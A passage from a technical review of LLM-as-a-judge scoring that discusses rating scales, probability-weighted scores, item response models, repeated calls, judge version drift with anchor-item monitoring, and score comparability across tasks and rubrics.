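| Selene 70B | 1–10 | 56.4% | 34.0% | 9.6% |
| Qwen2.5 70B | 1–5 | 35.7% | 51.8% | 12.5% |
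| Qwen2.5 70B | 1–10 | 38.9% | 44.2% | 16.9% |
| InternLM2.5 20B | 1–5 | 16.9% | 69.0% | 14.1% |
| InternLM2.5 20B | 1–10 | 34.3% | 33.8% | 31.9% |

A scale with more values produces fewer ties, but it helps only if the judge can tell the responses apart. With more values, the share of pairs that Llama put in the right order rose by 11 percentage points, and the share it put in the wrong order rose by 4. For InternLM, both shares rose by about 17 points, as they would if it had broken ties at random.

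How much scores crowd together depends on the judge as well as the responses. In *Judging What We Cannot Solve*, four judges scored the same solutions to research-level math problems from 1 to 10 with the same instructions. Two GPT-OSS models used the whole scale, while two Qwen3 models gave most solutions scores close to 10, although more than half of the model-written solutions were wrong. A pass mark of 8 would therefore exclude far more solutions with the GPT-OSS judges than with the Qwen3 judges. The two pairs differed less in how well they ranked solutions. With scores averaged over 64 calls, the GPT-OSS judges put a correct solution first on 67% to 72% of problems and the Qwen3 judges on 61% to 63%.

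Other judges avoid both ends of the scale. *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters* (2026) studies this central tendency in clinical scoring, where errors at the extremes can affect screening decisions most seriously.

### Scores from probabilities and internal states

Before a language model writes a score, it assigns a probability to each possible next token, the unit of text it produces. Girrbach and colleagues used these probabilities to get finer scores. If p(n) is the probability of the score n, the probability-weighted score is

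S = 1·p(1) + 2·p(2) + … + 10·p(10)

Suppose a judge gives one response an 8 with probability 0.9 and a 7 with probability 0.1, and another an 8 with probability 0.6 and a 7 with probability 0.4. At temperature 0 both get an 8, but their probability-weighted scores are 7.9 and 7.6. In principle, the weighted score is also the same on every call.

The researchers tried two alternatives. They asked the judge whether the response is good and used the probability of "yes" as the score. They also used a probe, a small model trained to predict quality from the judge's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing the text. The table shows how often each method scored the preferred response higher, averaged over ten benchmarks.

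| Judge | Written score, 1–10 | Weighted score | Probability of "yes" | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selene 70B | 78% | 82% | 74% | – |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 76% | 80% | 75% | – |
| Phi-4 | 74% | 80% | 76% | 80% |
| Qwen3 14B | 74% | 64% | 78% | 78% |

Girrbach and colleagues broke ties at random, so the written scores counted as correct on about half of them. Weighting improved three of the judges but made Qwen3 14B much worse, so it needs testing on each model. For the same three judges, weighting hardly changed the correlation with human or GPT-4 ratings of single responses. The weighted scores therefore mainly help rank responses that would otherwise tie.

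Weighting doesn't remove severity. A judge that puts nearly all its probability on 7, 8 and 9 still gives weighted scores between 7 and 9. Girrbach and colleagues point out that such scores can be shifted and stretched without changing their order, which they say effectively solves the calibration problem. Shifting and stretching can spread the scores over the scale, but finding the shift that makes one judge's 7 equal to another's still requires responses that both have scored.

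### Which scale to offer

Converting every score to a percentage of its range does not make different scales equivalent. In *Same Judgment, Different Scores*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5-mini score the same answers on 13 scales and converted the results to 0–100. The table shows some results for Arena-Hard, a benchmark of 500 difficult requests.

| Scale | Mean after conversion | Scores more than 10 points away from those on the 0–5 scale |
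|---|---|---|
| 0 to 5 | 97.4 | – |
| 0 to 10 | 93.3 | 6.2% |
| 0 to 100 | 93.3 | 6.6% |
| −5 to 5 | 97.6 | 5.0% |
| 3 to 15 | 94.3 | 9.4% |
| 0.3 to 0.7 | 88.3 | 23.4% |
| 0.74 to 1.48 | 89.9 | 28.8% |

Even switching between two of the most common scales, from 0–5 to 0–10, lowered the average score by four points. Across all the scales, changes of more than 10 points were less common on tasks with checkable answers, such as math and code (11.8%), than on tasks that need more judgment, such as writing (19.9%). Some of these changes may be ordinary variation between calls. When Kim and colleagues used the 0.74–1.48 scale in another analysis, only 13.8% of the Arena-Hard scores differed by more than 10 points.

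The end points of an unusual scale can matter far more than its width. On average over six benchmarks, 16% of scores changed by more than 10 points on a scale from 6.0 to 7.0, compared with 81.5% on a scale from 6.2 to 7.2. This is plausibly because the judge tends to give round numbers, and 7.0 is the top of the first scale but only 80% of the way up the second.

In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested which of three rating scales brings LLM judges closest to people. They had 12 graduate students and six language models score 150 items from six benchmarks. They measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which, unlike ordinary correlation, falls when one group scores higher than the other. This correlation between the average human and average model scores was 0.853 on the 0–5 scale, 0.805 on 0–10 and 0.840 on 0–100.

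They conclude that 0–5 works best overall, but the evidence for a general rule is weak. Each benchmark contributed only 25 items, and on MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions, 0–10 gave the best agreement. Changing the temperature could matter as much as changing the scale. For Llama 3.3 70B on the 0–10 scale, agreement ranged from 0.694 to 0.753 across four temperatures, a wider gap than between the 0–5 and 0–10 averages.

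The same experiment gives stronger evidence that scores from different scales should not be mixed. After conversion to a common range, the models' scores on the three scales agreed at 0.96 for moral choices but only at 0.74 for MT-Bench.

### What item response models add

Item response models, the family that includes the Rasch model, separate a response's estimated quality from the way a judge turns quality into scores. Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, used a graded response model:

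P(score ≥ k) = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(θ − β_k)))

Here θ is the quality of the response, and β_k is the quality at which the judge has a 50% chance of giving a score of at least k. The slope α measures how sharply that chance rises with quality. Choi and colleagues scored each response with the judge's original instructions and with three trivial variations that introduced typos, line breaks or synonyms. Each version of the instructions had its own α and β_k, but a response had the same θ under all of them.

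They then tested whether the trivial changes affected how closely each score grouped responses of similar quality, and measured how precisely the four scores determined θ. None of the seven judges met the study's standards for both on every criterion. More detailed instructions generally made the judges less sensitive to wording. Replacing a three-point scale with a five-point one made the estimates of quality more precise. When judges rated how engaging a dialogue was, for example, reliability rose from 0.70–0.87, depending on the judge, to 0.91–0.94. A seven-point scale brought no consistent further gain. Scores can be reliable in this sense without being right, because a judge that always rewards length will do so under all four versions, and length will then raise the model's estimate of quality.

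The judges' scales also differed from those of human raters. Choi and colleagues measured the gap in typical θ between responses given the highest score and those given the lowest. For dialogues, this gap was 1.7 to 3.2 times as wide for the judges as for people. Choi and colleagues interpret the wider gap as insensitivity to differences in quality, but it would also appear if the judges rarely used the extreme scores. If a judge gives its top score to the best half of responses, the typical response with that score lies at the 75th percentile of quality, compared with the 95th if only the best tenth get it.

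A rater can have the right overall severity and still be erratic on certain kinds of work. In *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026) looked for such cases in 1,600 summaries of news articles. Eight people and 17 small open-weight models had scored the summaries from 1 to 5 on four criteria. The researchers fitted a many-facet Rasch model to each group's scores and measured how far the actual scores were from the predicted ones. A summary counts as hard to judge on a criterion if this distance is large on average.

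The human raters' and models' estimates of quality correlated at 0.37, but their estimates of difficulty correlated at only 0.15. When Cong and colleagues compared only the expert raters with the larger models, the rank correlation for quality rose to 0.69, while the one for difficulty stayed at 0.09. On factual consistency, the models' hardest criterion, 75% of summaries were hard for the models and 51% for people. On coherence, 35% were hard for the models and 57% for people. A single margin of error for a judge's scores would therefore be too narrow for some criteria and too wide for others, even after correcting for severity.

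### What averaging repeated calls can fix

In Girrbach and colleagues' study, each judge scored the same response ten times at a temperature of 0.7. The most consistent judges gave their own most frequent score 70% to 80% of the time, and the least consistent did so 40% to 50% of the time. Averaging n calls divides the variance of this noise by n but leaves any systematic error unchanged.

In Sunkavalli's audit, scores from repeated calls had a standard deviation of about 43 points. Averaging three calls reduces this to 25 points, and averaging 100 reduces it to about 4, but Claude Sonnet 4.6's scores are still 189 points below the human reference.

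Lowering the temperature to 0 can also make scores more repeatable, but it discards the information in their variation. In *Rating Roulette*, Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) had three models judge whether summaries were factually consistent with their sources. The table shows balanced accuracy, the average of a model's accuracy on consistent summaries and its accuracy on inconsistent ones.

| Judge | One call | Majority of three calls | Without random sampling |
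|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 59.1% | 61.4% | 58.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled) | 69.8% | 72.3% | 69.3% |
| Qwen3 32B | 79.4% | 80.6% | 79.2% |

The majority vote gained one to three points, while turning off sampling gained nothing. Averaging also breaks ties, because the mean of several whole-number ratings can be a fraction. A few calls may be enough. In *Judging What We Cannot Solve*, the average of eight calls was typically within half a point of the average of 64 calls on the ten-point scale.

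Noise in an LLM judge's scores can matter when models are close in quality. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, had GPT-4o Mini score 200 answers per task ten times. The resulting uncertainty in the average scores was small compared with the full range of model scores but similar to the typical gap between adjacent models in the ranking.

Calling a judge more times does not remove a consistent preference. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), judges that tended to favor the first of two answers also favored it in the majority of repeated calls. A judge repeated its verdict 86% of the time, but two different judges agreed only 76% of the time.

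It is therefore often better to use extra calls to add judges. The variances in Sunkavalli's audit are enough to calculate how reliable the Portuguese essay scores would be, using generalizability theory's coefficients for rankings and levels.

| Calls | Coefficient for rankings | Coefficient for levels |
|---|---|---|
| One judge, one call | 0.72 | 0.60 |
| One judge, three calls | 0.77 | 0.63 |
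| One judge, unlimited calls | 0.80 | 0.65 |
| Three judges, one call each | 0.89 | 0.82 |

Three judges called once each are more reliable than one judge called any number of times, because averaging partly cancels out differences in severity and disagreements about individual essays. But these coefficients measure agreement with the average of many similar judges, not with people. All 11 judges were harsher than the human raters on the English essays, so even the whole panel's average was too low by 19% of the score range.

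## What happens when the judge model is replaced

A correction for a judge's severity works only while the judge stays the same. If the judge changes, average scores can rise or fall even if the quality of the work doesn't. The judge can change when a new version of the model has different weights (the numbers a model learns in training), as in Sunkavalli's essay audit. A provider can also change the model or its software without notice, and a user can edit the judge's instructions.

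*QuantiBias* (2026), a benchmark of how compressing language models affects their biases, reports an unannounced change in a Gemini judge. When the researchers had it score 150 answers again a day after the first round, its labels changed, although the researchers had altered nothing. A Claude judge's labels matched its earlier ones on 95.3% of decisions about whether an answer was an endorsement. The researchers then kept the software they used to call Gemini at one version. Where a comparison spanned the change, they scored both sides again on the same day.

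Editing the judge's instructions can also shift its scores. In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) told a Gemini judge to give the top score only to flawless work and to choose the lower score when undecided between two. On a scale from 0 to 1, these instructions lowered the judge's average scores for chatbot responses by 0.04 to 0.15 on four of five criteria.

AI developers have this problem in their own safety reports. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares the new model with earlier ones on difficult prompts, but OpenAI warns that scores from previous cards "should generally not be considered directly comparable" with these results, because policies, graders, datasets and other details change. OpenAI gave the same warning in its August update on GPT-5.6. Anthropic used Claude Mythos 5 as the judge in its audit of Mythos 5.1. Audits done before Mythos 5 existed must have used a different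 judge, so scores for the same behavior may not be comparable across successive reports.

### Origin, order and resolution

Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, distinguish three ways in which a new version can change the scores. They describe judge version v as a function that gives item x the score

s_v(x) = g_v(w_v · z(x) + b_v)

Here z(x) is a list of assessments of item x on separate criteria, such as soundness, evidence and novelty. The criterion weights w_v determine how much each assessment counts, b_v is a constant, and g_v is an increasing function that turns the total into a score.

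If only b_v changes, the origin of the scale moves, so average scores shift but the items keep their order. The user can calibrate the two versions of the judge by having both score some of the same items and fitting a curve that converts old scores into new ones.

If the judge's criterion weights w_v change, items can change order. Suppose proposal K deserves 8 for soundness and 4 for novelty, and proposal L deserves 4 and 8. A judge that weights the two criteria equally gives both a 6. If the next version counts soundness three times as much as novelty, K gets a 7 and L gets a 5. No curve can convert the old score of 6 into both 7 and 5, so the user has to rescore the old items with the new judge.

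If g_v becomes almost flat, the new judge gives nearly everything the same score. Converting the old scores would then be pointless, and the remedy is to find instructions under which the new judge works or not to use it.

Scores alone can show which kind of change has occurred, but not which criterion gained weight, because nobody observes z(x) directly.

### Three replacements

Zhang and Yang tested three pairs of open-weight judges, models that anyone can download and keep unchanged. The judges scored 348 research proposals based on machine learning conference submissions, which human reviewers had also rated. Forty-eight of the proposals were anchor items (12 sound, 12 flawed and 24 ordinary), and the other 300 were a pool for checking whether the results carried over.

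The table gives changes in the average score in standard deviations, with 95% intervals. Positive numbers mean the new version is more lenient. Kendall's τ is 1 when two sets of scores put every pair of proposals in the same order, and about 0 when the orders are unrelated.

| Replacement | Change on anchor items | Change on the pool | τ between versions | τ between two runs of the old / new version |
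|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | +0.31 (0.15 to 0.49) | +0.33 (0.24 to 0.43) | 0.61 | 0.70 / 0.68 |
| Gemma 3 to 4 | −0.30 (−0.61 to −0.01) | −0.11 (−0.26 to 0.03) | 0.51 | 0.70 / 0.82 |
| Mistral-Small 3.1 to 3.2 | +0.65 (0.34 to 0.96) | +0.45 (0.29 to 0.62) | 0.18 | 0.34 / 0.76 |

The new version of Qwen mainly shifts the zero point of the rating scale. It is about 0.3 standard deviations more lenient than the old version on both sets, and the two versions' rankings differ only slightly more than rankings from two runs of the same version.

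The direction of Gemma's average change is uncertain because the interval for the pool includes zero. The average is small because large changes in opposite directions partly offset each other. Compared with its predecessor, Gemma 4 scored the third of proposals that human reviewers liked least 0.80 standard deviations lower and the third they liked best 0.43 higher. Zhang and Yang classify this as a change of order. It also appears to be an improvement, because Gemma 4's scores had a rank correlation of 0.59 with the reviewers' soundness ratings, compared with 0.29 to 0.35 for the other five judges. A user who switched to Gemma 4 would get a better judge but could not add its scores to the series produced by the old one.

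The replacement judge, Mistral-Small 3.2, separated the proposals less well by score than its predecessor. It gave 93% of the pool the same score, so little can be concluded from its higher average. Its written justifications were still specific to each proposal. When asked only to list defects, it found more in the flawed anchor items than in the sound ones, which its predecessor had not done. The problem was therefore in converting its assessments into scores. Changing the temperature did not help, but rewording the instructions reduced the share of anchor items with the most common score from 90% to 65%. On a separate set of code reviews, the model still distinguished good work from bad.

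All three replacements would change which proposals a user selects. Zhang and Yang report that 37% of the proposals in the top 30% changed with Qwen, 39% with Gemma and 59% with Mistral. Another analysis in the same paper gives a range of 34% to 52%, so these figures are less dependable than the correlations. With Mistral, 86% of pairs were tied, so the selection depended largely on the rule for breaking ties.

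### Shared facts and conversion curves

A new version might score a proposal differently because it knows more about the subject. To test this, Zhang and Yang gave both versions of Qwen and of Gemma the same short list of facts from each proposal. If missing knowledge caused the gap between the versions' scores, sharing the facts should have closed it. The facts narrowed the gap by only 0.06 standard deviations on average, with a 95% interval from −0.04 to 0.16.

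Even this small effect may have had little to do with the facts. The researchers also tried lists of general statements about the research area that revealed nothing about the proposal. These narrowed the gap by 0.17 standard deviations for Qwen and 0.11 for Gemma, more than the real facts did (0.08 and 0.03).

However, the real facts covered only about 5% of the flaws that human reviewers had found, while lists of defects covered 29%. The lists seemed to narrow the gap for Qwen, but a planned replication with Mistral found no such effect. The experiments rule out basic facts as a remedy for these judges, but an expert's full assessment might still bring two versions closer together.

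Conversion with a single curve also failed. Zhang and Yang fitted a straight line from old to new scores on 24 anchor items and required it to remove two thirds of the average gap on other proposals. For Qwen, the line overcorrected and left a slightly larger gap in the opposite direction. For Gemma, the fitted line was

new score = 2.5 × old score − 11.67

which turns an old 8 into an 8.3 but an old 4 into −1.7. The old Gemma had given all the anchor items scores between 6 and 8, so they contained almost no information about how to convert lower scores.

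A better sample solved part of the problem. A line fitted to 80 proposals drawn at random from the pool met the two-thirds requirement in 77% of draws for Qwen but only 23% for Gemma. Even a line fitted to the whole pool removed less than 8% of the variation in how much individual proposals' scores changed. For Qwen, the changes measured in two separate runs correlated at only 0.25, so much of that variation is noise that no curve could predict. For Gemma they correlated at 0.81, so most of what the line missed was a stable difference between the versions.

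### Checking a new judge with 200 calls

Zhang and Yang propose auditing a new judge with about 200 calls on anchor items before using it to score anything important, checking for the most serious failure first.

| Check | Sign of trouble | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Resolution | More than half the scores are identical, or sound and flawed items differ by less than 0.30 standard deviations | Do not use the new judge |
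| Order | The versions agree less on order than two runs of either version do | Rescore old items or keep the old judge |
| Origin | More than 10% of items change sides at the acceptance threshold | Calibrate on the anchor items |

The thresholds for resolution and origin were fixed before the audit was tried on two further pairs of old and new judges. GPT-5.5 was 0.45 standard deviations stricter than GPT-5.4 on the anchor items, while DeepSeek's pro model was 0.42 more lenient than its flash model. Both new judges kept their resolution, but more than 10% of items crossed the acceptance threshold, so the audit's recommendation was calibration.

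Zhang and Yang checked this advice for the GPT pair on 220 more proposals. The shift was larger there, at 0.73 standard deviations, and the two versions disagreed about acceptance on 33% of proposals instead of 12.5%. Calibration on the anchor items reduced the disagreement to 19%. The shift estimated from the anchor items had been too large for Gemma and too small for GPT, so the audit detects a shift more reliably than it measures its size.

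The check for order is less convincing. On the anchor items, all four pairs with repeated runs fail it, including Qwen and GPT, which Zhang and Yang treat as suitable for calibration. Applied literally, the check would require nearly every user to rescore. A more useful rule would specify how much extra reordering is acceptable for a particular use.

About 24 anchor items were enough for judges that had not lost resolution, if the set included both sound and flawed work. When eight items were chosen without regard to quality, 62% of samples could not be used to compare sound work with flawed work.

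### Version drift in peer review

A new judge can rank items in a similar order to the old one and still reverse many decisions. In *Same Papers, Different Verdicts*, Guo (2026) had 20 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic review submissions to ICLR 2027, a machine learning conference. The models wrote their reviews in November 2026, before the conference made its decisions. They used the official scale, where 1 and 2 recommend rejection and 3 and 4 recommend acceptance.

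Ratings from Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, favored acceptance for 62% of 183 random papers. Ratings from Opus 5.5, released in September, favored acceptance for 10% of the same papers. On 60 random papers, the share fell from 68% with Gemini 3.8 Flash to 15% with Gemini 4 Hydrogen. Across both comparisons, 127 papers moved from acceptance to rejection and none moved the other way. When Guo ran each of these four models twice on a sample of 24 papers, at most five papers switched between acceptance and rejection from one run of a model to the next.

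Across the three companies, six of the 11 changes from one model generation to the next lowered the share of submissions accepted by 25 to 71 percentage points, and the other five changed it by no more than 12. Stating a target acceptance rate in the instructions did not make the versions agree. When told to give a 3 or 4 to roughly the top 30% of submissions, Opus 4.6 accepted 92% and Opus 5.5 accepted 12%.

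After each review, the models also estimated the paper's percentile among all submissions. On 57 papers, the percentiles from Opus 4.6 and 5.5 had a rank correlation of 0.73, although the shares of papers they accepted differed by 44 percentage points. Two runs of the same version correlated at 0.87 or more, so changing the version also changed the ranking, but much less than the verdicts.

To find where the shift arises, Guo removed all scores and recommendations from the reviews, leaving only the critiques, then had each version rate both versions' critiques without seeing the paper. This splits the change in acceptance share into three parts. The critique part is the effect of substituting the newer version's critique, and the scorer part is the effect of having the newer version rate the same critique. The verdict part is the remainder, which reflects how far a version's original rating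 differs from the one it gives its own critique.

| Versions | Papers | Total change (points) | Critique | Scorer | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 to 5.5 | 79 | −51 | −35 | +14 | −30 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash to 4 Hydrogen | 24 | −71 | −51 | +1 | −21 |
| GPT-6 Sol to GPT-6.1 Sol | 24 | −25 | −4 | 0 | −21 |

For Opus and Gemini, the largest part of the change between versions comes from the critiques. Even after a rewrite removed evaluative wording, the Opus 5.5 critiques listed a median of 27 weaknesses per paper, compared with 12 for Opus 4.6. GPT-6.1 Sol checked the weaknesses against the text of 30 papers and found support for 83% of those from Opus 5.5 and 87% of those from Opus 4.6. Opus 5.5 therefore seems to reject more papers partly because it finds more real faults. A constant correction for severity would wrongly treat this closer reading as harshness.

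The effect of replacing the judge depends on what the judge can read. On critiques of 22 papers, Opus 5.5 was 17 points more lenient than Opus 4.6 when both rated the critiques alone, but 14 points stricter when both could also read the papers.

These shifts make a fixed acceptance threshold unusable across versions. A rule that flags every paper rated below 3 would flag 4 of 22 papers in the main sample under Opus 4.6 and 21 of 24 under Opus 5.5. Testing both versions on old papers might not reveal the problem. The gap was only 14 points on 21 papers from the previous year's conference that neither version claimed to recognize.

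Guo suggests setting a separate cutoff for each model version, such as accepting the top 30% of papers by that version's ratings. The two Opus versions then made the same decision on about 46 of 56 papers, up from 32 when their ratings were used directly, and the Gemini versions on 50 of 60, up from 27. But the separate cutoffs did not measurably improve agreement with human reviewers. A cutoff that always accepts 30% also cannot show whether one year's submissions are better than the previous year's. Guo has registered further tests against the conference's decisions, due on December 16, 2026.

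### Has the judge changed, or the system?

A falling score can also mean that the work has become worse. A company that monitors its chatbot with an LLM judge needs to know whether the chatbot or the judge has changed before it withdraws a chatbot update. Li distinguishes the two cases by having the judge score fixed anchor items that people have already labelled. The chatbot's new answers are not among these items, so only a change in the judge can affect their scores.

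Before monitoring begins, the judge scores every anchor item. During monitoring, the current judge scores one randomly chosen anchor item again after every five new answers. With all scores between 0 and 1, each check produces a gap

g = (judge's score − human label + 1) / 2

which is 0.5 when the judge and the human agree. Let q₀ be the average gap at the start.

The test then works like a series of bets that the judge has become harsher. It starts with a wealth of 1, and each check multiplies the wealth by

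1 + λ(q₀ − g)

The stake λ depends only on earlier checks and is small enough that the wealth cannot become negative. If the judge has not changed, g averages q₀ and every bet is fair. If the judge has become harsher, g tends to fall below q₀ and the wealth grows. A second series of bets tests for greater leniency, and each criterion has its own two series.

Ville's inequality (1939) limits the chance of a false alarm. In a fair game that starts with a wealth of 1, the chance that the wealth ever reaches M is at most 1/M. With one criterion and an alarm at 20, the chance of a false alarm is therefore at most 5% in each direction, or 10% in total. This limit holds no matter how long the monitoring lasts or how often someone checks the results.

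Suppose q₀ is 0.5, λ stays at 1, and an update makes the judge score every anchor item exactly 0.2 lower than its human label. Then g is 0.4, each check multiplies the wealth by 1.1, and the alarm sounds at the 32nd check, after about 160 new answers. Real scores vary from item to item, so the alarm usually takes longer to sound.

An ordinary significance test at the 5% level lacks this protection when someone repeats it after every check, because the chances of a false alarm accumulate. In Li's simulations on chatbot responses, the repeated test raised a false alarm in 75% of runs where nothing had changed, compared with 3% for the betting test.

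A second betting test checks the scores of new answers for a drop. If only this test raises an alarm, the monitor attributes the change to the system. If the anchor test also raises an alarm, either earlier or within a set number of answers afterward (Li's "guard window"), the monitor attributes the change to the judge. When only the system has changed, the monitor can wrongly attribute the change to the judge only if the anchor test raises a false alarm, and Li's settings limit that risk to at most 10%.

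The opposite error, flagging only the system when the judge has changed, has no fixed limit. A harsher judge also lowers the scores of new answers, so the system alarm may come first. Li tested this with the stricter instructions, using 200 anchor items and 120 runs. The judge changed in every run, and the system also got worse in half of them. The monitor flagged only the system in 29 runs with a guard window of 50 answers, and in 10 runs with a window of 300. In another test, with a larger artificial shift, Li used only 50 anchor items and checked one after every 20 answers. The monitor then flagged the system alone in 48 of 60 runs in which only the judge had changed.

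Small changes take many checks to detect. Replacing Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3.5 Flash raised most average scores by 0.02 to 0.07. The monitor detected the change in all 60 runs on chatbot responses and 50 of 60 on summaries, typically after about 500 new answers or slightly more. It never attributed the change to the system, but this was an easy case because a more lenient judge does not trigger an alarm for falling scores.

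The error guarantee also depends on an accurate starting average, q₀. Li treats q₀ as exact because the judge has scored every anchor item once. But if the judge's scores vary between calls, the average from that single round can differ slightly from the judge's true average, and a long enough series of bets can then lead to a false detection of drift. Averaging several initial calls per item would reduce this risk.

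When the judge and the chatbot change together, the monitor reports only the change in the judge, so the company has to recalibrate the judge before it can assess the chatbot. The anchor test also tracks only the average gap. A change like Gemma's, with lower scores for weak work and higher scores for strong work, could leave that average almost the same. Separate tests for weak and strong anchor items could detect such a change, but each test would have fewer checks and would need a higher alarm threshold to keep the same overall guarantee.

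## Whether scores carry over between tasks, rubrics and languages

Two raters, or two versions of a judge, can score the same anchor items, so a user can measure how far their scales differ. Tasks can't be compared this way, because no response belongs equally to, for example, a poem task and a proof task. A gap between the two tasks' average scores could therefore reflect a difference in quality or in scoring standards, as could a gap between two raters who scored no items in common. Hiring more raters does not resolve this ambiguity.

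Examiners can compare the difficulty of exam questions when the same students answer all of them. If each student has a single ability that applies to every question, a question with lower scores must be harder. The assumption of a single ability is much less plausible for poems and proofs, because a person or a language model can be good at one and bad at the other.

### Labels, consequences and positions

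Anyone who wants a 7 to mean the same on two tasks has to decide what the two 7s should have in common.

| What the score refers to | Example | What becomes comparable | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| A verbal label | The poem and the proof are both "good" | The rater's verdict by each task's own standards | Whether the standards are equally demanding |
| A consequence | Both save the user an hour | The size of that effect | Any merit that does not contribute to the effect |
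| A statistical position | Both are in the top tenth for their task | Standing among responses to the same task | Whether one task's responses are better overall |

Labels are the most common choice and the least reliable, because people adjust them to what they expect. For example, a restaurant with 3.5 stars on the Japanese site Tabelog often counts as excellent, while one with 4.5 stars on Google Maps in the United States is considered ordinary (Zhou, Resck and colleagues, 2026, *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores*).

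More precise labels can help evaluators agree. Licht, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *Consistent Human Evaluation of Machine Translation across Language Pairs*, blame vague descriptions such as "mostly correct" for some of the disagreement between evaluators of translations. Their scale defines each score by how much meaning two sentences share. For instance, a 2 means that important information differs or is missing, and a 3 means that only unimportant details differ. In a test with six languages, average agreement (kappa) for translations into English was 0.43 on their scale and 0.34 on an ordinary five-point scale. For translations out of English, it was 0.67 and 0.52. The new scale had only four points, which may have made agreement easier, and for Indonesian into English it produced much lower agreement than the ordinary scale.

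Scores have a common unit if they measure a shared consequence, such as minutes saved or people harmed, but someone has to estimate it. Licht and colleagues also tried a measure of this kind, asking evaluators to repair a translation with the smallest possible corrections and count the critical errors. Agreement was 0.31 and 0.53, no better than on the ordinary scale.

A score's rank within a set, such as its percentile, is easy to calculate but can't be used to compare the level of quality between sets, because a tenth of the poems in a set are in its top tenth even if all of them are bad.

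### Different rubrics, different scores

Many developers replace a single overall score with a rubric, a list of criteria that a response either meets or fails, and report the share of points earned. This share depends on the criteria as well as the response. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026) models the chance of meeting a criterion as

P = F(a(z − b))

where z is the quality of the response, b the difficulty of the criterion, and a its discrimination, or how sharply it separates better responses from worse ones. F is a rising curve that equals 0.5 at zero.

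Suppose F is the logistic curve, a = 1 and the response has quality 0. Its expected score is 73% of the points on a rubric whose criteria all have difficulty −1, but only 27% if they all have difficulty 1. Discrimination also changes the gaps between responses' scores. With b = 0, raising quality from 0 to 1 adds 23 percentage points when a = 1 and 45 when a = 3. Estimating a and b for each rubric does not by itself make scores comparable across rubrics, because z is quality as that rubric measures it.

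Using one rubric everywhere removes this source of variation. *CyclicJudge* (2026) compares MT-Bench, which has varied questions, with MindEval, whose scenarios are all simulated therapy sessions scored with the same rubrics. The variance between scenarios was roughly 10 to 100 times smaller on MindEval. The shared rubrics are one likely reason, but the MindEval scenarios also differ only in the user's profile, so this comparison cannot separate the effect of the rubric from that of the task.

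### When the question changes a scorer's severity

Raters may not be equally severe on different tasks. In *Using Large Language Models to Assess Teachers' Pedagogical Content Knowledge*, Yang, Wang and Zhai (2025) studied answers from 187 science teachers who watched three classroom videos and described what they noticed about the students' ideas and how the teacher in each video responded to them. Three trained people, GPT-4 and an older kind of machine-learning model trained on human scores each marked every answer 0 or 1.

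The table shows each scorer's leniency in logits. Higher values mean that the scorer gave a 1 more readily.

| Scorer | Question about students' ideas | Question about the teacher's response |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.93 | 5.19 |
| Three human raters | −0.28 to −0.23 | −1.27 to −0.69 |
| Machine-learning model | −0.37 | −1.60 |

Yang and colleagues fitted a separate model to each question, so only the gaps between scorers can be compared across questions. GPT-4 was more lenient than the average human by about 1.2 logits on the question about students' ideas and 6.1 on the question about the teacher's response. If an answer had a 10% chance of getting a score of 1 from the average human, its chance with GPT-4 would be 27% on the first question and 98% on the second. A correction estimated on one question would therefore not work on the other.

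Changing the video mattered much less. The standard deviation of the scorers' severity was 0.50 logits on one question and 2.52 on the other, while the part that depended on the video had a standard deviation of 0.09 and 0.36. Yang and colleagues suggest that judging a teacher's response requires more interpretation than identifying students' ideas. But there were only five scorers, GPT-4 alone accounts for most of the increase, and newer models may behave differently.

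How much the choice of judge affects scores also varies by task. Mehrabi, Aliannejadi and Siro (2026), in *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge*, had four open-weight models score answers in 27 languages from 1 to 5, using nine versions of the judge's instructions. Most of the answers were references written by people. Differences between judges accounted for 44% of the variance in scores for summaries, 25% for question answering, 22% for math and under 1% for translation. The share for translation was about 5% without the one dataset of machine translations, whose quality varied between languages. Two judges that agree on translations may therefore still need a large correction to make their scores for summaries comparable.

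### Differential functioning

A rater who is equally severe with everything can be corrected with one number. This fails if the rater is harsher on one group of responses than on others of equal quality, which is known as differential rater functioning. In a Rasch model, it appears as an extra term:

severity of rater j on group m = α_j + β_jm

Here α_j is the rater's general severity and β_jm is the adjustment for the group. The corresponding effect for a test question is called differential item functioning. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) describes it as a difference in how a question works for groups of equal ability, caused by something other than what the test measures.

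To establish either effect, the analyst has to compare cases of equal quality, which requires an estimate of quality that the bias has not affected. If all raters mark poems down by the same amount, the poems will get lower quality estimates and no rater will look biased. The same problem arises when researchers test language models in several languages. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* points out that a language model's ability itself changes with the language, so it is unclear which groups to treat as equal.

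Some comparisons need less than full measurement invariance. Suppose a score equals an intercept, plus a slope times quality, plus noise. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* describes a weaker condition, *metric invariance*, which requires the slope to be the same in every group but allows the intercept and noise to differ. A one-point gap between two average scores within a group then represents the same difference in quality in every group, but averages from different groups still can't be compared with each other.

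### Nine language models on a human hate speech scale

Sachdeva and Boudol tested whether a scale developed with human raters works the same way for language models. They had nine models, including Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, answer the ten questions of the hate speech corpus on 5,990 comments. They then fitted a many-facet Rasch model to these answers alone and compared the resulting scale with the human one.

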